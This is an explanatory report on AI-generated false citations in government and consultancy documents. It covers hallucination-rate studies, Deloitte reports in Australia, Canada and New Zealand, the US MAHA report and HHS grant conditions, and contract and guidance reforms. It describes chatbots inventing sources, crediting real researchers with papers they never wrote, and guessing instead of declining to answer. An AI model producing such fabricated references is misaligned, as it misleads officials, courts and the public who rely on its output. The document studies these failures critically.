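A study in *Nature*, cited in The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6% of academic papers from 2025, up from 0.3% in 2024. The article also reports that more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 may contain invalid references. That is about 1.6% of them, whereas 2.6% would be 182,000. The smaller number may count only papers whose suspect citations were confirmed as invalid on a closer check.

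The same article reports that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It found over 100 hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers, roughly 1.3% of those it examined. Experts on language models wrote these papers, and the papers passed peer review, so expertise is evidently not enough to prevent hallucinated citations.

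The rates are much higher when researchers check a model's uncorrected output. The Next Web also cites a study of several models in which only 26.5% of the generated references were entirely correct. The other 73.5% includes any real articles cited with the wrong year or page number, as well as invented ones. The Next Web doesn't name the models or say whether they could search the web, so an official can't use the 26.5% figure to predict how accurate the references from a current chatbot with web search would be.

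Naboulsi's 74% figure for prompts that asked for citations is a share of answers, not of references. If one reference in ten is false and the errors are independent, an answer with two references has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with ten has a 65% chance. A model could therefore look far worse in one study than in another without being less accurate.

The best available figures for models with retrieval are the error rates of 17% to 33% that Naboulsi cites for legal research tools. The difference between these and the 74% does not measure the benefit of retrieval, because the studies used different models and questions, and a legal tool's errors can include misdescribing a real case. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to put the same questions to the same model with search on and off, and count fabricated and misattributed citations separately.

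### Why subject and prompt matter

The South African reference list fits the pattern that models are least reliable on subjects few people have written about. It cites "Deep learning", a famous 2015 article in *Nature*, with the correct volume and pages, while all five of the invented references named concern AI in Africa. This is weak evidence, because officials may have added the correct entries themselves, as they must have done with many of the submissions.

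The prompt can make the problem worse. Suppose an official asks for five peer-reviewed articles since 2021 on how parking charges affect shops in one medium-sized town, and only one exists. A model that supplies five has to invent four or cite articles about something else. The number, dates and place all make the request harder to meet with real articles, and the model may lack information about how few exist. If the official instead asks "what research exists on this, if any?", the model can answer with one article or none.

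### How often current models guess

A model that admits ignorance more readily should invent fewer sources. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

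It would be easy to read the first figure as meaning that 59% of Astra's answers are false. In fact, the rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

When Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. This rate excludes lucky guesses because they count as correct answers.

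A model with a high rate can still make fewer mistakes than one with a low rate, if it knows more. Here are two imaginary models, each asked 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 66 |
| Questions declined | 41 | 534 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

An official who chose Model B for its low rate would get more wrong answers than from Model A, and each answer it did give would be more than twice as likely to be wrong. Model B would give fewer wrong answers on a subject that neither model knows, such as the town's parking policy. If their rates stayed the same, 100 questions that neither could answer correctly would produce 59 wrong answers from Model A and 11 from Model B. The official therefore needs to know the model's accuracy on the subject at hand as well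 as its hallucination rate. The test covers facts, not bibliographies, so none of the published rates measures how many of the references a model lists will be false.

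## Consultants' reports to governments in Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Governments buy much of their analysis from consultants and may not know when a consultant has used a chatbot. Between May and November 2025, public bodies in Canada, Australia and New Zealand published three Deloitte reports that contained serious errors. Deloitte is a network of legally separate accounting and consulting firms that share a name.

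| | Australia | Newfoundland and Labrador | Wellington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | welfare compliance system | health workforce | council staffing |
| Price | A$440,000 | about C$1.6 million | NZ$435,000 |
| Main errors | invented works and a false court quotation | nonexistent papers credited to real researchers | miscounted staff and overstated pay |
| Did AI cause them? | yes, by Deloitte's account | probably, since Deloitte used AI for some citations | not established |
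| Money returned | the final instalment | none known | none known |

The three cases don't show that Deloitte is more careless than its competitors, because after the Australian case reporters had a particular reason to look closely at Deloitte's work.

### The Australian welfare report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise people on benefits who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte had to compare the software's code with the law and official policy. Its 237-page final report was dated 4 July 2025.

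According to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, was the first to expose the false references. A journalist took the concerns to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August. The inquiry listed four suspect works, and the department later released it with its own letters to Deloitte.

Two of the references were to books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed, though she had published blog posts with similar titles. One footnote cited pages 47–9 of a nonexistent book. A journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist.

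The remaining citation gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney, although the journal and issue were correct. Deloitte cited it to support a recommendation about modular software design, but the article argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) notes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The quotation appeared in a summary of Deanna Amato's case against the government over "robo-debt", an earlier automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments. A false account of a court case is more worrying than a badly formatted footnote because the review was meant to compare software with the law.

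### How a formatting job produced false sources

Deloitte explained the errors on 2 September, in a letter the Department of Finance has since released. Just before delivering the report, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own chatbot platform, for two tasks they regarded as part of publishing. They asked for a shorter version of their summary of the Amato case, and they entered their source list and draft citations to have the tool "complete" the citations in the right style. Staff then reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others.

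This is a plausible way for false references to arise, since a chatbot rewrites whatever it edits, and a request to complete an entry makes it more likely to fill any gap. But Deloitte doesn't reproduce the source list in its letter, though it calls the list "complete", so the explanation leaves open whether the two Crawford books were on it. If they were missing, the tool probably added them. If they were already there, the error happened earlier, and formatting cannot be the whole explanation.

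The department had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool inside its own computer system for analysing the software's code. That agreement did not cover footnotes or court cases. Nor did Deloitte promptly tell the department what had gone wrong:

- On 22 August it said that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list, although the court quotation was in the main text.
- On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the cause.
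- About a week later Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told her department that AI was the cause.
- On 12 September Deloitte withdrew its statement.

Rishniw also demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. She argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Paoli reports that the firm had to make a partial refund.

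The department posted a corrected report on 3 October, which Region pointed out was a Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. The methodology section now disclosed the use of AI, but according to HRD it mentioned only the approved tool for analysing code. Nobody had blamed that tool for the errors, and the section left out the AI that had caused them.

Eleven days later, Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte in Australia, apologised and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the September letter, in which Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output in accordance with its policies. The difference matters to other clients because Deloitte needs to enforce its rules if staff skipped the review, but needs better rules if staff followed them and still missed invented books.

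### Real researchers, nonexistent papers

The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte for a 526-page plan to address its shortage of nurses and doctors. The plan came out in May 2025. In November, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, published by the local news site The Independent, revealed that the plan cited at least four research papers that do not exist.

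Some of the false citations named real researchers. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor at Dalhousie University, was listed as an author of a paper that she said "does not exist". She had worked with only three of the six other listed authors. Such a citation can easily fool a knowledgeable reviewer, who recognises the researchers and knows they study the subject. Looking up the authors makes the citation seem more credible, so a reviewer has to search for the paper itself to find that the citation is false.

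Deloitte Canada replied that it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations. It said AI had not written the report, but that staff had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations. The provincial health department also defended the report, telling Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, that its long-term value lay in a model for forecasting how many health workers the province would need, and that the false citations had not affected the model.

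The government also showed Deloitte a draft of its reply to The Independent's questions, and the firm asked for "a small edit". The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's own review. The edit is blacked out in the released emails, so outsiders can't verify the department's account. The health minister disliked the draft and wrote her own statement instead.

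A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which replied in May 2026 that it had no power to investigate. The province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, but the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, which had no part in the report. Accounting standards may therefore not apply when an official hires a well-known accounting firm for advice.

### Wellington's 330 surplus jobs

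The Wellington case concerns numbers rather than references. The city council's chief executive commissioned Deloitte in August 2025 to look for savings. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), the firm compared the number of staff per 1,000 households with a benchmark and concluded that the council had 330 too many. Removing them would cut the workforce by 18.5% and save NZ$33.9 million.

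By late August 2026, the count had fallen apart. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) lists the errors that journalists and council staff had found:

- Deloitte double-counted current employees with vacant roles.
- It counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked.
- It overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million.
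- It assumed that jobs with "project" in the title were duplicates.
- It used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group.

A council paper called the assumptions behind the 330 figure "inherently flawed". It gave 284 as a more accurate number but did not correct for other possible mistakes.

The published figures are enough to reconstruct roughly how such errors reach a savings estimate. A calculation of this kind has two steps:

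surplus jobs = current staff − (households ÷ 1,000 × benchmark staff per 1,000 households)

saving = surplus jobs × average cost of a job

If 330 jobs are 18.5% of the workforce, Deloitte counted about 1,784 full-time jobs, against a benchmark of 1,454. The $33.9 million saving is about $102,700 a job, which suggests that it is an annual figure.

If the count includes an employee both as a person and as a vacancy, the number of current staff rises by one but the benchmark doesn't change, so the surplus also rises by one. Because the surplus is much smaller than the total staff, the same error is a much larger percentage of the surplus. If the council's whole correction of 46 jobs came from the staff count, an error of less than 3% in the number of staff would have inflated the surplus by 16%.

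The salary error affects the second step. A librarian who works half the week on a full-time rate of $80,000 costs the council $40,000, and entering $80,000 doubles the apparent saving from cutting the job. It would be wrong to subtract the whole $21.5 million from the $33.9 million, however, because the overstatement covers all staff and the saving covers only the surplus jobs. Spread evenly over 1,784 jobs, it comes to about $12,000 each:

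| | Deloitte's report | Rough correction |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 1,784 | 1,738 |
| Staff allowed by the benchmark | 1,454 | 1,454 |
| Surplus jobs | 330 | 284 |
| Average cost of a job | $102,700 | $90,700 |
| Annual saving | $33.9 million | $25.8 million |

The corrected saving is about a quarter lower. It isn't the council's figure, and it depends on the assumptions that Deloitte calculated its average cost from the overstated total and that the surplus jobs would have cost the average amount.

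The correction also doesn't change the benchmark, which may be the weakest part of the calculation. The old Taxpayers' Union data probably described the councils that Wellington was compared with. If those councils had increased their staff by 5% since that data was collected, the benchmark would be 1,527 jobs and the surplus would drop to 211. The Public Service Association (PSA), the union for council workers, objected to the comparison itself. Counting households leaves out the social housing and other services that Wellington provides and many councils don't, as well as the 22,000 people who come into the city each day to work.

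### Did AI write the Wellington report?

Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview on 1 September 2026 that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI". He didn't say which parts or how he knew. Deloitte neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokesperson had said the week before that the firm uses "AI-enabled tools where appropriate" and that a human must sign off on any analysis, findings and conclusions.

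Even if Little is right, AI may not have caused the errors. A chatbot could have written the text around figures that an analyst had miscalculated in a spreadsheet. Analysts were counting vacancies twice and mixing up part-time and full-time pay before chatbots existed. A language model could make the same mistakes if somebody gave it the payroll file, but nobody has published evidence that this happened. To find out, the council would need the spreadsheet or code behind the figure of 330 and a record of whether a person or a model produced it.

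PSA's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), a statement issued six days after the interview, drops the uncertainty and refers to "an AI-penned report" as fact. The union was protesting against a net cut of 47 jobs that the council had announced that day. The council attributed the cuts to budget constraints, and the union didn't claim that Deloitte's report had caused them.

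The council could also trace the Wellington figure back to data and recalculate it, which would not have been possible with an unsupported estimate. Council staff knew who worked part-time and which desks were empty. A resident reading the published report could not have found these errors, whereas anyone with a library catalogue could have identified the invented books in the Australian report.

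### Why a corrected bibliography is not enough

Deloitte defended its conclusions in all three countries. In Australia it wrote that its corrections did not "impact, affect or change" the findings and recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance remained. This argument is reasonable for much of the Australian report. If analysts read the software's code and found that it departed from the law, their finding doesn't depend on whether a book about administrative justice exists. Likewise, the forecasting model in Newfoundland may not depend on the papers that didn't exist.

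However, this has to be shown for each conclusion separately. A reference should show readers where a claim came from. If the firm replaces an invented source with a real one after publication, readers learn only that someone has since found support for the claim, not that any existed when the firm made it. Someone looking for a source to fit a finished sentence is also likely to stop at the first study that agrees with it, without looking for studies that don't.

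Rudge expected the corrected Australian report to replace an invented reference with one real one, but he found "five, six or seven or eight" in its place. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. Deloitte's reviewers may instead have added every relevant source they could find after the embarrassment of the first version. Rudge's observation fits both explanations, but it does show that the correction went beyond fixing typing errors.

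The risk is greatest when a cited study supplies a number. Paoli reports that the Newfoundland plan used made-up papers to draw conclusions in cost-effectiveness analyses. Suppose that a province considers paying 100 nurses a $5,000 bonus each, or $500,000 in total, and that replacing a nurse who leaves costs $60,000. A report cites a study in which such a bonus prevented ten departures, which would save $600,000, so it recommends the bonus. But the study does not exist, and the best real one found that the bonus prevented six departures, which would save $360,000. The firm could correct the footnote and leave the recommendation unchanged, but the recommendation would be wrong because the bonus would cost $140,000 more than it saved.

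The health department's defence doesn't address this problem, because a model's correct forecast of a nurse shortage doesn't show whether bonuses are a good way to reduce it.

The Wellington report had no bibliography to correct. Deloitte was "satisfied" that its conclusions reflected the work performed and its professional judgement, but the council's own correction changed the main number. The conclusion that the council has too many staff might still hold, since 284 is a large surplus, but a plan to cut exactly 330 jobs would not. Other parts of the report don't depend on the count. For example, only 20% of the council's contracts were in its central management system, a finding Little considered useful even though he dismissed most of the rest of the report.

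Working papers would be better evidence than a new reference list. Dated drafts, interview notes and the source list that Deloitte's staff gave to the chatbot could show what the team had read before it reached its conclusions. The Australian department received a version of the report with the changes marked, but the covering email was headed "Not for distribution". Deloitte reviewed the errors itself, under the direction of its chief risk officer.

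### What governments changed in their contracts

Australia had suitable contract terms before the scandal. The government published model clauses for suppliers that use AI on 17 March 2025, almost three months after it hired Deloitte (AGS, *Legal update no. 327*). The clauses were not mandatory (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025).

The government has since made disclosure a standard part of hiring consultants. According to an email that the Department of Finance released, new templates for two panels of approved suppliers require the agency to either forbid the use of AI or consent to it. If the agency consents, the supplier must explain which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The supplier may then use only the approved systems, and must check their output and keep detailed records. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the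 government also planned a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery".

A firm that bears full responsibility for a report may still have limited liability. Deloitte's letters to the Australian government carry a standard notice that a scheme under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability.

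Newfoundland and Labrador acted faster, changing its contract templates ten days after The Independent's story and adding further safeguards in January. The Canadian Press found nothing about AI in a copy of the province's 2023 contract with Deloitte, obtained under access-to-information law (*Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*, 2026). A provincial AI policy that covered consultants took effect in April 2025, a month before the plan came out, but it evidently didn't stop the false citations.

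Bidders must now declare every intended use of AI, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026). The province can refuse or modify a use, audit it, and order the supplier to switch off an AI feature. Among the other provinces, as of March 2026, Alberta required companies to keep records of their AI use in case of an audit, Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia had disclosure rules for information technology contracts, and Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no AI provisions.

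The United States may adopt a similar rule. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) describes a draft clause that the federal government's purchasing agency published in March. It would require contractors to disclose any AI system they use to perform a contract. British guidance, *PPN 017* (2025), suggests asking suppliers whether they used AI to write their bids, which is a separate question from how they will write the report.

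Disclosure at the bidding stage would probably not have prevented the Australian errors by itself. Deloitte asked permission for the AI use it had planned, but the errors came from a late task that staff thought of as formatting, and few bidders would think to declare that about six months in advance. The rule that suppliers may use only approved systems is more useful because it also covers unplanned uses, and the records would let the department see what staff had typed into the chatbot. But the rule depends on staff recognising that tidying footnotes with a chatbot counts as using AI.

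Declarations by suppliers also do not address errors that officials introduce. Newfoundland's ten-year education plan, published a few months after the health plan, contained false citations as well. Its authors, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, said the errors had probably entered the text inside the government, after they submitted their draft. The education department later called the AI-generated citations "unacceptable" and promised that people would verify any AI used within government.

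Neither Australia nor Newfoundland appears to have introduced an automatic refund for false citations. Australia recovered money because it could tie the last instalment to the quality of the final report. Newfoundland had paid in eight instalments, and in March 2026 it was still "reviewing options related to compensation".

The new terms also focus on how suppliers use AI rather than on a general right to see their working papers, so they would be little help to a council in Wellington's position. If an analyst made the mistakes in a spreadsheet, Deloitte could truthfully declare that it had not used AI in the calculation, and the council would still have an estimate of 330 surplus jobs that included vacant positions. A right to see the spreadsheet before paying would have let council staff compare it with the payroll, whether a person or AI had filled it in.

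## US health policy documents with non-existent studies, and the court's response

In August 2026, a US federal judge stopped the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from applying new conditions to grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The conditions were based partly on studies that seem not to exist. Fifteen months earlier, a commission led by the department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had published a report with the same problem.

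### The children's health report

The Make Our Children Healthy Again report came out in May 2025. It has 522 footnotes and attributes chronic disease in American children to ultra-processed food, environmental chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medical treatment, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of the sources appeared not to exist. Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies* says that NOTUS reporters had spent five days going through the footnotes.

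One footnote credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper on adolescents' mental health during the pandemic, in volume 176, issue 12 of *JAMA Pediatrics*. The link didn't work, and the issue contained no paper with that title. Keyes told the reporters that she had done research on the subject but had not written the paper. A search for the exact title of another source returned only the commission's own report.

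The reporters also asked researchers whether the report described their real studies correctly. These are some of the problems they found:

| Claim in the report | Problem with the source |
|---|---|
| Doctors overprescribe in 25–40% of mild asthma cases | The paper appears not to exist, and its supposed first author denied writing it |
| Drug advertising has led to more prescriptions of ADHD drugs and antidepressants for children | Neither of the two studies cited is in the journal named |
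| Therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine | The review cited did not study therapy |
| Antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800% between 1993 and 2009 | The study found an eightfold increase between 1995 and 2005 |
| Screen time affects children's sleep | The study was of college students, and the journal was wrong |

The commission could have cited real research for its asthma claim, because Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the cited study, had done similar work. But Farber said the claim would still be "clearly an overgeneralization", because his data came from one public insurance programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015.

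The seven missing sources were 1.3% of the footnotes. Someone who checked ten footnotes at random would have had about a 13% chance of finding at least one, much lower than for the ENISA or South African documents. A reviewer short of time would probably do better to start with the footnotes that support a number or a recommendation.

### Signs of a chatbot

Invented references suggest that somebody used a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that the Washington Post also found a marker left by OpenAI's software in dozens of the footnotes. This more direct evidence strongly suggests that somebody copied references from an OpenAI tool, but it doesn't show that the tool wrote the report's text or that the marked footnotes were the false ones.

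The White House did not confirm any use of AI and called the errors "formatting issues", according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*. Formatting could explain a wrong issue number, but not a paper that its supposed author never wrote, unless someone used a chatbot for the formatting, as Deloitte's staff did in Australia.

The government removed the seven references and said the report's substance had not changed. NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version. Removing the references did not provide evidence for the claims they were attached to, so readers still had no good reason to believe the asthma figure.

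The report would have been hard to challenge in court. American courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and the report was meant to inform a later strategy. The conditions on the teen pregnancy grants, by contrast, determined who could receive federal money.

### Seven articles about "body literacy"

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. After administrative and support costs, three quarters of the money is for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and a quarter is for developing and testing new ones.

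On 23 June 2026, HHS invited grant applications under new conditions, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes. Recipients had to include abstinence education, avoid content that would "normalize" sex among minors, and teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding "how the body functions in a state of health". Three days later, HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which had two years left.

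Four organisations sued on 14 July. Three had lost grants: Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state, and Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, which runs sexual health programmes in Iowa and Nebraska. The fourth was SIECUS, a group that campaigns for sex education.

The plaintiffs' brief, published by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, disputes a claim that girls taught body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent" than other girls. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, checked the seven articles that HHS cited on body literacy and reported in a sworn declaration that she could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

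The real articles didn't support HHS's claims either. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), one that HHS cited on adolescents' decisions about sex was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Another, which HHS cited for the claim about abstinence, reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility.

Talmor was working for the side that stood to gain from finding errors, but HHS could have refuted her by producing the articles. The merits section of HHS's *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) does not mention the citations. The department argued instead that courts should defer to its judgement within a "zone of reasonableness", and that a full discussion was impossible at such short notice.

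Crosscheck says that five of the articles "were not real", which is a stronger claim than the court made, and three of the five seem to be garbled references to real work. It also attributes a federal appeals court's words to a different federal appeals court.

### What the judge decided

In his ruling on 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support HHS's claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, and did not need to, because the legal problem would be the same if an employee had invented the articles.

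Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which also governs the transportation department's rules, the court had to decide whether the policy was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning poorly explained or at odds with the evidence. Cooper wrote that HHS was entitled to its own views on teenage pregnancy, even on whether it was worth preventing.

He concluded that HHS had probably broken the law in several ways:

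- It did not define terms such as "normalize", so recipients could not tell what they were allowed to teach.
- It gave no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, although Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for programmes that teach only abstinence.
- It required body literacy in programmes that were supposed to repeat proven methods, while admitting to a "near absence" of national standards for teaching it.
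- It did not acknowledge or explain large changes, such as cutting the length of the main grants from five years to two.

The court's 61-page opinion mentions the false citations in one sentence and a supporting reference. Most of the court's objections would have stood even if all seven articles had been genuine, so the case doesn't establish that a false citation is enough to block a policy. The false citations left HHS with even less evidence for body literacy than it seemed to have. Another judge had struck down an earlier version of the policy in October 2025, partly because HHS had given no reasoned explanation for it.

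Cooper also rejected explanations that the government gave too late. At the hearing, its lawyer said that not every programme had to cover abstinence or body literacy, but this contradicted the notices. Courts consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made the decision. HHS therefore could not have saved the notices by finding a real study during the lawsuit, and would have had to issue them again. Deloitte was treated less strictly in Australia, where its client accepted new references for old conclusions.

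### The money did not come back

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that bars HHS from applying the policy until the case ends. Cooper warned that conclusions reached this quickly, without the department's full records, could change.

The plaintiffs had shown that the policy was probably unlawful, but the judge did not restore the cancelled grants, worth nearly $70 million according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). It was unclear whether only the separate court that hears contract claims against the federal government could order the payments. The plaintiffs therefore still had no money to run their programmes.

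The docket showed no appeal by 1 September, according to Crosscheck, although the government had 60 days from the ruling to file one. In late September, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported on a letter in which members of Congress said that HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million, with less than a week left in the financial year. In October, Hennepin County's lawyers alleged that the government had illegally awarded prevention funds to a contractor linked to President Trump, out of public view and unusually quickly (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

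### When a false citation is harmless

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must also take account of "prejudicial error", so a court normally won't set a decision aside unless the mistake mattered. To test a false citation, a reader can cross out the source and every claim that depends on it, then check whether the agency's remaining reasons still support the decision. If they do, the error was probably harmless. Otherwise, the court will probably cancel the decision or send it back to the agency.

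An agency may give two reasons for a decision, only one of which depends on an invented study. A court can uphold the decision if it is confident that the agency would have made the same decision for the other reason alone. If an invented study happens to contain the right number, the decision is still legally vulnerable because the agency had no basis for the number when it used it.

In October 2025, in *KMG Wires v National Faceless Assessment Centre*, India's Bombay High Court set aside a company's tax assessment because the tax officer had relied on three court rulings that did not exist. The officer had also overlooked a supplier's reply that supported the company, so here too the false citations were not the only fault. The court sent the case back for a new assessment and told officials to cross-check AI results before using them.

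### A toll decision with an invented study

Suppose a city needs a federal agency's permission to charge drivers $9, as New York did. (A challenge to the city's own decision would normally fall under state law, where the tests vary.) The agency's written decision states that it will approve the toll only if car trips fall by at least 10%. As in the earlier New York example, the toll raises the generalised cost of a trip from $30 to $39. The agency takes an elasticity of −0.8 from a study and calculates:

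(39 ÷ 30)^−0.8 = 0.81

Trips would fall by 19%, so the agency approves the toll. Then somebody discovers that the study doesn't exist. Crossing it out removes the elasticity, the 19% and the only evidence that the toll meets the agency's own condition. The result depends heavily on the missing number:

| Elasticity | Fall in trips | Meets the 10% condition? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8, from the invented study | 19% | Yes |
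| −0.5 | 12% | Yes |
| −0.3 | 8% | No |

A court should probably cancel the approval or send it back to the agency. If the agency then found a real study with an elasticity of −0.5, it could approve the toll again, but only in a new decision that opponents could challenge. The court might have upheld the approval if the original decision had also included a sound forecast of 12% from a travel demand model and said this forecast was enough by itself.

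Now suppose instead that the forecast comes entirely from that model, and the invented study is cited only in the introduction, after a sentence about how much drivers dislike traffic jams. Deleting that sentence would not change the forecast or the reasons, so the error is legally harmless. It would still be embarrassing, and opponents would have good reason to check every other source.

A study cited in the introduction can still be essential to an agency's case. For example, the introduction might cite an invented study for the claim that congestion costs the city $500 million a year. Forty pages later, the agency might justify a toll that costs $60 million a year to run by calculating that it would cut the cost of congestion by 15%, or $75 million. If congestion really costs $300 million, the toll would save only $45 million, less than it costs to run. A reviewer therefore has to check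 every place where the agency uses the claim before concluding that the false citation is harmless.

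## What official guidance tells officials to check

Britain, Canada and Australia all tell officials to check what a chatbot gives them, but none of their main documents explains how to check a reference or an estimate. Much of the guidance is advisory, and a British official could easily follow a version the government has since replaced.

### Which rules are current, and which are binding

The British rules have changed quickly. In February, the UK Government (2025) replaced a framework from January 2024 with its *AI Playbook*, which sets out ten principles with advice on each. Three months later, it launched a website called the AI Knowledge Hub. Baroness Lloyd (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, that the Hub supersedes the Playbook. But the Government Analysis Function still recommends the Playbook in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)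 guidance, best practice and standards*, a list of approved guidance for government analysts. The Government Digital Service also planned to update one of the Playbook's chapters in April 2026.

The newer version is firmer on accuracy. The Playbook advised staff to have a process for testing AI tools, whereas the UK Government's Hub principles state that outputs are not always accurate and "you must verify them". Neither explains what counts as verifying. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* also ask public services to validate outputs before using them.

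The most demanding British document is *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, which covers quality assurance for all government analysis. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice that people must either follow or give a reason for not following. It requires that "All analysis shall be assured", partly by somebody other than the analyst. The book defines analysis as collecting, manipulating and interpreting information for use in decisions, so a one-page chatbot brief counts if somebody uses it to make a decision. However, the government standard behind the book states only that its detailed guidance "should be followed", which makes even the requirements less absolute.

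Councils and others who want the Department for Transport's money or approval for a transport scheme also follow its Transport Analysis Guidance. This guidance covers modelling and appraisal rather than chatbots, but it contains numerical tests that the AI guidance lacks.

Canada's main document is the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, last modified on 12 August 2026. A shorter government list of dos and don'ts, *Generative AI in your daily work*, dates from June 2025. Both are advisory. A binding directive applies when AI makes or informs an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit. The directive doesn't cover research or brainstorming, so a brief on whether to introduce a congestion charge would normally fall outside it. Parts of the guide are also out of date. Its example of a model with outdated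 training data is still ChatGPT-3.5, with data up to early 2022.

Australia has stricter rules for agencies than for individual documents. The current version of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December and binds most central agencies. Under the government's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies have 12 months from that date to begin screening each new use of AI, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses. A use needs a full assessment if, for example, it could cause more than insignificant harm or would materially influence administrative decisions.

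The Australian Government's *Appendix A* excludes "incidental" uses that don't meet these criteria, such as internet searches with AI functions. An official could therefore find a false study through an ordinary search engine without anyone having assessed the risk. The government's separate advice for staff, *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, covers this situation better. Its advice to check outputs for accuracy applies to consultants as well as employees, and both are accountable for whatever they use. The DTA (2025), the agency responsible for digital government, announced it in October.

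The US budget office's April 2025 memorandum binds federal agencies, but its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, which is roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and provide human oversight. A generated brief that is one of several papers an official reads would probably not qualify. The transportation department's August 2026 policy is more useful for such briefs because it requires a qualified employee to validate AI results used in a final document.

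### Five questions about the rules

| Question | AQuA Book | UK AI Knowledge Hub | Canada's guide | Australia's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone open the sources? | Not explicitly | Staff must verify outputs, by any method | Staff should compare with trusted sources or ask an expert colleague | Staff should check accuracy, by any method |
| Must figures be reproducible? | Yes, as a principle | No rule | No rule | No rule for a brief |
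| Who signs? | An approver, after an independent check | A person validates high-risk decisions | The user is responsible and tells a manager | The user is responsible; a board or senior executive oversees high-risk uses |
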